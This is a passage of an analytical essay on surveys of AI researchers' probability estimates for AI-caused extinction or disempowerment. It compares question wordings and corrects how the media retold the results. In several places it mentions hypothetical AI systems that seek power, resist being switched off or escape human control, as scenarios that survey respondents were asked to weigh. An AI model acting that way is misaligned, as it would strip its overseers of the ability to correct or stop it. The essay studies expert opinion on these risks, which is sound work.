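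By the end of the project, Gates had interviewed 97 researchers, and 91 of them had responded to this argument. Of those, 55 (60%) called it valid at some point. The figure may overstate their agreement, because it includes people who also called the argument invalid at another point, and because Gates often argued back. Researchers who rejected the argument commonly said that nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that human oversight would prevent the problem.

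The interviews suggest that many respondents to the 2022 ESPAI would take loss of control seriously but had rarely considered it in detail. They might well give a higher answer when a question mentions it. However, 17 of the 97 interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than badly aligned AI, even though Gates's arguments to them were about systems that pursue the wrong goals or resist being switched off. If these 17 also thought misuse was the more likely cause of extinction, their answer to the control question should have been less than half their answer to the general one.

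## Surveys that ask the same person about several causes

Seventeen of Gates's interviewees called misuse a bigger problem than badly aligned AI, but they did not estimate how large either risk was. The ESPAI does not provide separate estimates for each cause, because each respondent answered only one extinction question, and subtracting one group's median from another's does not give the risk from other causes. A within-person design, which asks each respondent about several causes, can provide them. If a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind at 10%, and of one caused by loss of control at 4%, that person attributes 40% of the risk to loss of control. If every respondent answers both questions, a survey team can report the typical share and how much it varies. It can also count the people who rate the narrower event as more likely than the broader one.

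This design also needs fewer people. Suppose the two 2023 wordings had worked as intended, so that dividing the mean answer to the loss-of-control question by the mean answer to the general question gave the share of risk from loss of control. Given that survey's group sizes and the spread of its answers, this share would still have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even with 1,982 respondents. If individual estimates of the share had a standard deviation of 30 points, asking 400 people directly would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

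The main drawback is that respondents see the causes side by side, so the list may change what they think. Someone who had never considered loss of control will consider it after seeing it on the list. This is a bigger problem for a survey of what researchers worry about unprompted than for a survey of how they divide the risk after thinking about the options.

### How to divide a risk

Causes overlap, so survey teams must decide how to classify mixed cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, argues that misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition can all contribute to the same outcome. It notes, for example, that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. A company in a hurry might skip its security checks, criminals might steal its AI system and order it to attack a power grid, and the system might then spread in ways the criminals cannot stop.

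Suppose a respondent sees a 4% chance of catastrophe from loss of control alone, 3% from misuse alone and 3% from both together, for a total of 10%. If the respondent counts the mixed cases under both causes, the answers will be 7% for loss of control and 6% for misuse, which add up to 13%. Neither answer is wrong, but a reader who assumes the causes are mutually exclusive will think the respondent made a mistake.

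One solution is to divide the outcomes by whether a particular event happens along the way. The same paper does this with E, an existential outcome such as extinction, and C, an AI catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

If there is a 20% chance of such a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that it would end in an existential outcome if it happened, the first part of the total risk is 6%. If there is also a 4% chance of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment, the total is 10%. The two parts cannot overlap, even if the same causes contribute to both.

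A survey could use "people lose control of AI" as C, so that every case either meets C or doesn't. The answers would show how often respondents expect loss of control to be involved, but not how often they think it would be the cause. For example, people might lose control of some AI systems shortly before an unrelated group released an engineered virus.

The survey team must also choose between asking for the probability of each cause directly and asking people to assume that a catastrophe has happened and say what caused it. The second approach makes it easy to compare answers from people who disagree about the total probability of catastrophe. But the question is odd for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, and in 2022 a quarter of ESPAI respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%.

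An average of shares also counts everyone equally, whereas a few pessimists can dominate an average of outright probabilities. The average share therefore better describes what researchers typically think.

Finally, the software can require answers to add up to 100%, as it did for the ESPAI's five-outcome question. This prevents totals like the 164% that doctors gave for a heart-attack patient, but it makes the answers depend more on which options are listed. Naming three more diagnoses roughly halved the average probability that doctors gave to gastroenteritis. Respondents may likewise give loss of control a higher total if the list has three kinds of it and one kind of misuse than if it has one of each.

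### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a two-question survey of people who worked on long-term risks from AI. It went to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two academic centres, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) responded.

In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one (the research question), the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the other (the intentions question), it was AI systems not doing what "the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% for the research question and 30% for the intentions question, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

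The same people answered both questions, so the difference is not due to one group having more pessimists. Some respondents explained the difference in comments. One, who answered 26% and 66%, thought that the alignment problem might have no solution, or that researchers might find one but AI builders might apply it badly or not at all. More research would not prevent these failures, so they count only towards the question about intentions.

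Another respondent answered 10% to the research question and 5% to the other, reasoning that a truly massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people, including some that could lead to nuclear war. So neither question is a narrower version of the other, and a respondent can consistently give the higher answer to either one.

The comments also show how much one person's answer can depend on how they interpret the question. One respondent gave 50% to the intentions question, but had included futures in which nobody ever builds AI capable enough to bring about a nearly ideal world. They said their answer would be more like 15% on what they considered the most plausible narrow reading. That difference of roughly 35 percentage points is much larger than the ESPAI's gap of a few points.

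Like the ESPAI's control question, the intentions question excludes criminals whose AI systems do exactly what they want. But Bensinger did not ask about misuse or about AI risk as a whole, so his results do not show what share of the risk his respondents attributed to AI systems not doing what was intended. He also asked about a much broader outcome than extinction or severe disempowerment. In a discussion of the results, he said he would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while others took the term to mean losing most of it.

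The answers varied greatly by employer. These are the figures for the intentions question.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone except MIRI staff and those who gave no affiliation | 28% | 26% |

Only 27 people named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI, so each figure for a single organisation depends on a few answers. Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they responded. He also thought some might have given higher answers because they knew he considered the risk high.

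### Five scenarios for an AI catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came closer to dividing the whole risk among its causes. In August 2020, they sent a survey to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded (56%). They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". They published a summary in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

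| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
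| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios".

The first three scenarios in the table are forms of loss of control. The team added up each respondent's answers for these three, and the median total was 50%. This figure measures the share of the risk that a typical respondent attributes to loss of control, and the ESPAI does not provide one like it. Readers could not have calculated it from the published medians alone, because the medians for the three scenarios add up to at most 37.5%.

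The mean shares for war and misuse add up to between 30% and 36%, so even researchers who specialise in AI safety and governance thought, on average, that people's deliberate actions would cause about a third of AI catastrophes.

The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

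The choice of scenarios may have influenced the 50% figure. Three of the six options involved loss of control, so a respondent who had no idea and divided the probability evenly would have given loss of control 50%. At most 4% of respondents can have done this, because an even split gives every option about 17% and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. But people who were unsure may still have started from something like an even split and adjusted it. Researchers could test this with a list that has three kinds of misuse and one kind of loss of control.

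The team also had trouble keeping the scenarios separate. It told respondents to exclude AI-related wars from "misuse", and the other two kinds of loss of control from "easy-to-measure goals". These instructions leave unclear which scenario covers a war in which an AI weapon stops obeying its owners. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* acknowledges that the scenarios were not fully exclusive and advises readers to treat the results only as indications of what people find plausible.

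The definition of a catastrophe was another difficulty. It covered anything that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls far short of its potential. When a reader objected that this combined the dangers of too much AI and too little, the team confirmed that it did and said the instructions should have made this clear. Some of the probability that respondents gave to "other scenarios" may therefore reflect futures in which people are too cautious with AI.

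The same survey also asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. A respondent who gave the median answer to both questions would put the risk from the three forms of loss of control at 5%, though it may be that no respondent did.

### The same reversal in a different group

Bensinger found it odd that these answers were lower than his own results. Clarke and his colleagues had asked about existential catastrophes from any AI cause, including misuse, and got a median of 10%. Nine months later, Bensinger surveyed some of the same organisations and got a median of 30% on his intentions question, even though it left out most misuse. The ESPAI also got a higher answer to its narrower question.

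This is much weaker evidence of a wording effect than the ESPAI, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys. About 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other survey, and MIRI staff gave very high answers. The outcome Bensinger asked about was also at least as broad as the other survey's, and some respondents may have counted smaller shortfalls as "drastically less".

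The answer formats also differed. Bensinger left a blank for the answer, while the other team offered 33 options, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen of them were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger suggested that such a list makes low answers seem more normal. In Karger's experiment, people similarly gave far lower estimates after seeing examples of rare events.

Neither survey can replace a survey of machine learning researchers. Safety researchers have probably thought more about how a catastrophe might happen, but many chose their jobs because they were worried about loss of control. An older survey of about 550 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom suggests that the choice of experts affects the estimates. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article about the five-scenario survey, Müller and Bostrom's respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative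 fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with about 7% for those in ordinary technical research.

### What machine learning researchers find concerning

The closest evidence from a large sample of machine learning researchers is the 2023 ESPAI question on eleven worrying scenarios. The 1,345 people who received it rated how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Grace and colleagues report these shares for the five scenarios that worried the most people.

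| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the other scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right". In the other, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions. More than 30% of respondents, but no more than 71%, were worried about each scenario. The two ranked seventh and tenth out of eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern".

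According to the preprint's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, six scenarios each substantially or extremely concerned more than half of respondents. Five of those are in the table, so at least one of the two wrong-goals scenarios drew that level of concern from no more than half.

Greater concern about engineered viruses than about AI with the wrong goals is compatible with the high probabilities of extinction that researchers gave when asked about loss of control. A rating of concern depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might happen. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a group will use AI to make a dangerous virus in the next thirty years, but only a 1% chance that such a virus will ever cause extinction. The same person might see an 8% chance of extinction from loss of control, mostly after 2060. They could reasonably worry more about the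 virus over the next thirty years and still think loss of control is the more likely cause of extinction.

The ratings also don't measure how much more one scenario worries a person than another. "Extreme" is the highest option, so someone who chooses it for both deepfakes and a rogue AI may still consider one worse. The percentages measure how many people are concerned, so a danger that researchers somewhat disagree about can rank below one that almost all of them accept.

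Mowshowitz finds the two sets of answers hard to reconcile. He writes that anyone who sees a 10% chance of human extinction from AI should be extremely concerned, as he is. That is a fair objection to someone who gives a high probability of extinction within thirty years but expresses little concern. It has less force against someone who expects the danger later, since the general and control questions had no time limit and the 100-year question covered later decades too.

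Mowshowitz also suggests that people may report concern for social reasons, so that the ratings reflect what it is normal to find "concerning" as well as what is likely. Deepfakes were already in the news in 2023, and worrying about them would not have sounded eccentric. If social reasons did influence the ratings, they probably lowered those for the wrong-goals scenarios. Mowshowitz thought that researchers' worries were "in all the wrong places".

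The ranking is still evidence against interpreting the 10% median on the control question to mean that researchers see loss of control as the greatest danger from AI in general. If they did, they should have ranked the wrong-goals scenarios near the top, and they did not. The worries that people described to O'Donovan's team in their own words are also evidence against that interpretation. But the ranking doesn't show whether researchers think loss of control is the most likely way for AI to cause extinction.

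The public data could help show which causes respondents had in mind when they answered the general question. Of the people who rated the scenarios, roughly 640 should also have answered the general question and 320 the control question. If people who were extremely concerned about wrong goals gave higher answers to the general question than people who were extremely concerned about engineered viruses, that would suggest that respondents were mostly thinking of loss of control when they read "future AI advances". The comparison would not show how each person divided the risk, because nobody gave a probability for each cause.

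### Whether researchers expect AI to seek power

In a separate part of the 2023 survey, between 649 and 667 people judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least an "even chance" (40% to 60%) for every trait except "take actions to attain power".

Grace and colleagues call power-seeking arguably the most sinister of the eleven traits, because it is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. If researchers thought power-seeking was very unlikely, a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control would be hard to explain.

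The answers don't support a conclusion that strong. A median below "even chance" can still mean a considerable probability, since the next option down covered 10% to 40%. A researcher might see a 30% chance that some systems will seek power by 2043 and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe if they do. That puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% before counting anything that happens later. People could also lose control without any system seeking power, as in the automated economy that nobody can reverse.

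Other answers suggest that respondents did not expect AI to be easy to control. In the same set of questions, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently surprise people. These traits make loss of control more plausible, but software that is only unreliable can have them too.

### The survey of language researchers

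In the 2022 survey of computational linguists by Julian Michael and colleagues, 36% thought it plausible that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a catastrophe. This wording seems to exclude a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, because the terrorist decides to release it. It includes a rogue AI, and perhaps also the misread radar, if the system's mistaken warning counts as a decision.

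The statement is therefore closer to the control question than to the general one. But the team did not include a matching statement about people deciding to misuse AI, so the result cannot show which cause the respondents thought more plausible. The respondents were also only about 5% of the target population. The statement describes a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war, which would not necessarily cause extinction.

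### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No large survey of machine learning researchers has yet published each respondent's probabilities for several causes of an AI catastrophe. Several recent surveys meet only some of these criteria.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, without mentioning AI, and the organisers did not ask anyone to divide the total by cause. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

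They did ask whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for attempts by people to seize power with AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where extra resources would do the most good, so the answers don't necessarily mean that safety leaders now think misuse is the more likely disaster. Someone who considers misaligned AI the greater danger might think that it already gets a larger share of the money.

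One attendee also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read memos before the event had argued for prioritising human takeovers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their opinions earlier, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent. The average for misaligned AI also combines opposing views. People who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

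The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had many more respondents, but it asked for each person's greatest worry and not for probabilities by cause.

Kauk asked language models the ESPAI's general question word for word, and then asked them to choose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. This simple format would also suit researchers well, and a survey of people could easily add the second question. However, a single choice doesn't show how someone divides the risk among the causes. A person who attributes 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 30% to each of two other causes gives the same answer as one who attributes all of it to rogue AI.

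The four causes also overlap. Kauk's description of malicious use includes people who deliberately spread uncontrolled AI agents, and the description of an AI race includes competitors who hand control to AI systems. Someone who thinks companies will race to build AI that nobody can stop could reasonably choose either "AI race" or "rogue AI". If such people choose "AI race", the count for rogue AI will understate how many people expect loss of control.

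A follow-up to the general question could avoid both problems: "Suppose this happens. How likely is it that people had already lost the ability to correct or stop the AI systems involved?" A respondent who answered 10% to the general question and 60% to the follow-up would be assigning a 6% probability to a catastrophe that involved loss of control. That probability could never exceed the respondent's general figure, and it would include loss of control from any cause, such as a race, a theft or a design error. People who answered 0% to the general question could skip the follow-up, as long as the survey team reported how many did.

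## How the answers have been reported and used

Most people who have heard of the ESPAI results know them from articles, talks and books, whose writers often leave out which question a number came from. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey lists ten notable citations, five of them in the New York Times. One of the five, an essay, includes a version of the best-known claim about the survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

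### Three versions of one claim

The claim spread through a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave in early 2023 to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris and Raskin are two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. According to The Singju Post's transcript, they told the audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct from "our inability to control AI". They then asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who made it saw a 10% chance of a crash. The claim is the first takeaway listed for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

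On 24 March, the day the podcast came out, the New York Times published the essay, which Harris and Raskin had written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) repeated the plane comparison but described the survey differently. The presenter Lester Holt gave a third description in an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, a transcript of which was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Video Link*.

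| Version | Share seeing a chance of at least 10% | Cause | Outcome | Matching question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Half | Inability to control AI | Extinction | Control question |
| Essay | Half of "over 700" | "Future A.I. systems" | Extinction or severe disempowerment | General question's cause with the control question's figure |
| NBC interview | Nearly half | AI | An extremely bad outcome such as extinction | Five-outcome question |

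The talk's figure comes from the question about loss of control, the only 2022 extinction question with a median answer of 10%. At least half of the 162 people who answered it therefore gave 10% or more. The essay's "over 700" counts everyone who took part in the survey, most of whom were not asked that question. The essay also calls them researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts selected them because they had published at two conferences, regardless of who employed them.

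The essay's claim that half of researchers gave 10% or more was only slightly too high when applied to AI risk in general instead of loss of control. The median answer to the general question in 2022 was 5%, so at most 74 of the 149 respondents, just under half, can have given 10% or more. In 2023 the share was 47%. Writing that the typical researcher put the general risk at 10% would have been a much bigger mistake, because that is twice the actual median.

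### The critics and the 162 answers

The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, and asked the New York Times to correct the essay. She objected that the questions were vague and that only 149 and 162 people had answered them. She also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had checked the claim and pointed out that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was a stretch to present 81 people as half of all AI researchers, who number in the hundreds of thousands.

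Mitchell's number, 81, is exactly half of 162, so it supports the claim as a description of those who answered. It may not be an actual count, though. Assuming somebody answered exactly 10%, a median of 10% would require at least 82 people to have answered 10% or more. If only 81 had, the median would have been halfway between the lowest of their answers and the highest of the rest, for example 7.5% if those were 10% and 5%.

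Mathias Sundin raised a different objection in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and concluded that the question had a response rate of 4%. But the survey software showed the question to only a random subset of respondents, so his calculation counts people who were never shown the question as not having answered it.

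A response rate should be the share of people offered a question who answered it. Of the 738 respondents, 162 (about 22%) answered the control question. If the software had been set to offer it to 22% of everyone contacted, about 940 people could have received it, and the response rate would be 17%, the same as for the whole survey. Sundin also gave the 22% as an alternative response rate and called it low, but this repeats the mistake, because most of the other 78% never got the question.

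The small group makes the result less precise. If 162 randomly chosen people split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the share answering 10% or more runs from about 42% to 58%, so it is fair to describe the share as "about half" but not as "most". The interval for the mean answer runs from 16.5% to 24.5%.

The total number of AI researchers hardly affects these margins, because a random sample of 162 is almost as informative about 300,000 people as about 10,000. AI Impacts got a similar result when it repeated the question in 2023 with four times as many people. The share was 51%, with an interval of about 47% to 55%. This later survey supports Harris and Raskin's number better than the one they cited, though they could not have known its result in March 2023.

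A larger sample does not help if the wrong people are in it, and "AI researchers" is too broad a term for people who published at two conferences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the 2023 survey, telling Scientific American that AI ethics conferences are also top venues. She had ignored her invitation to take part, as she generally does when strangers email her to ask for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people who are keen to have their voices heard. Her guess about junior people is consistent with AI Impacts' finding that highly cited authors were less likely to respond.

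Sundin's best argument was that Harris and others had two similar questions to choose from and quoted the one with the higher median. He also showed that selective quoting could easily make researchers sound like optimists. Of the 559 people who answered the five-outcome question in 2022, 110 gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, and a writer could quote that number without adding that only 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

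He also disliked the plane comparison, because nobody had built the plane or knew how to. He said that asking AI researchers about superintelligent machines was like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, after three more years of rapid progress. The comparison is also weak because everyone in a plane crash dies, whereas the question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered. But the comparison would still be forceful if it used the question about AI risk in general, which had a median answer of 5%, since few passengers would board if half the engineers saw at least a 5% chance of a crash.

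### Errors in retelling

Other people changed the claim further as they repeated it. *The dark side of AI*, in the Manila Bulletin, describes the survey respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to", which makes another organisation's survey sound like a set of conversations.

In an article for Time that Sundin quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". Like the talk, this omits severe disempowerment, although none of the ESPAI questions asked about extinction alone. It also omits loss of control, so the figure appears to cover all AI risk.

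Other reports confused the probability that researchers gave with the number of researchers who gave it. BroBible's headline, "Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct", leaves out the 10%. Anyone who answers 1% also believes that AI could cause extinction. On the five-outcome question in 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, so well over half thought one was possible.

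One online forum user mistakenly wrote that a "median 10%" of researchers believed AI would cause extinction. A commenter explained that 10% was a probability researchers had given, not a share of researchers. Misreading the general question's median of 5% in the same way would suggest that 95% of researchers see no danger, when at least half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more.

In January 2024, Gizmodo reported new survey results and mixed up the two extinction questions in a new way. *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by giving a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That was the median answer to the general question, while the median for the question about loss of control, which Gizmodo was describing, was 10%. The article also said that about half of the optimistic researchers saw a "non-zero"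 chance of extinction. About half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and this excludes those who gave it a non-zero chance of 1% or 2%.

A journalist could easily link the general figure to loss of control. When IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) asked Grace how extinction might happen, she described AI agents that acquire resources for their own goals and come into conflict with people. Her example of the danger is reasonable, but a reader who sees it next to the 5% may take that number to be the probability of that scenario.

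Means and medians can mislead readers even when they are labelled correctly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years as 14.4%. That figure is correct, except that the question also covered disempowerment, but the median answer was 5%, and a reader who sees only the mean will think the typical researcher is far more worried. Comparing the 14.4% mean with the general question's median of 5% also makes AI seem more dangerous over the next century than over all time. The general question's mean was 16.2%, so there is no contradiction when both figures are means.

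### Books, policy papers and the 2026 debate

Some of the strongest recent arguments about losing control of AI cite answers to ESPAI questions that don't mention control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which opens with a 2022 result from the five-outcome question, that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The page attributes this result to 738 people, but 559 people answered the question.

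The choice of year matters more, because the share had fallen to 38% by 2023 and that result had been public for well over a year when the book came out.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite the newer figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a policy paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They report the 38% accurately, including the assumption that machines will outperform people at every task.

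In their introduction, they write more loosely that many experts see "around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction", citing the ESPAI and two collections of other people's estimates. The wording nearly matches the ESPAI's general question, but the median answer to that question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. They then argue that governments should not accept a 10% chance of extinction, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. By that standard, a 5% chance would be unacceptable too.

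The general question also suits the proposal by Scher and colleagues better than the control question would. They are mainly worried about AI that takes power from people, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse and other dangers. The control question would be more relevant to a proposal that dealt only with keeping AI systems under human control, although its wording may have raised respondents' estimates.

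In September 2026, the public debate focused on the views of individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It compared this with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%.

Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than the ESPAI's similar-looking 10%, because it covers only extinction within the next ten years. The median researcher answered 5% even for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Readers can't infer the profession's views from a few famous people's estimates, or use the ESPAI to judge whether those estimates are right.

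### How to report the two results

To report either result accurately, writers have to name the cause and give the whole outcome, including disempowerment. They should also say whether the average is a mean or a median, and count only the people who answered that question. Giving both averages shows that some answers were much higher than the typical one. Writers who quote both results should add that different people answered the two questions, so that readers don't subtract one from the other. These sentences use the 2023 figures, which come from the larger groups.

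For the general question:

In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 1,321 respondents gave a median probability of 5% (mean 16%) that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

For the control question:

In the same 2023 survey, a separate random group of 661 respondents gave a median probability of 10% (mean 19%) that human inability to control advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.
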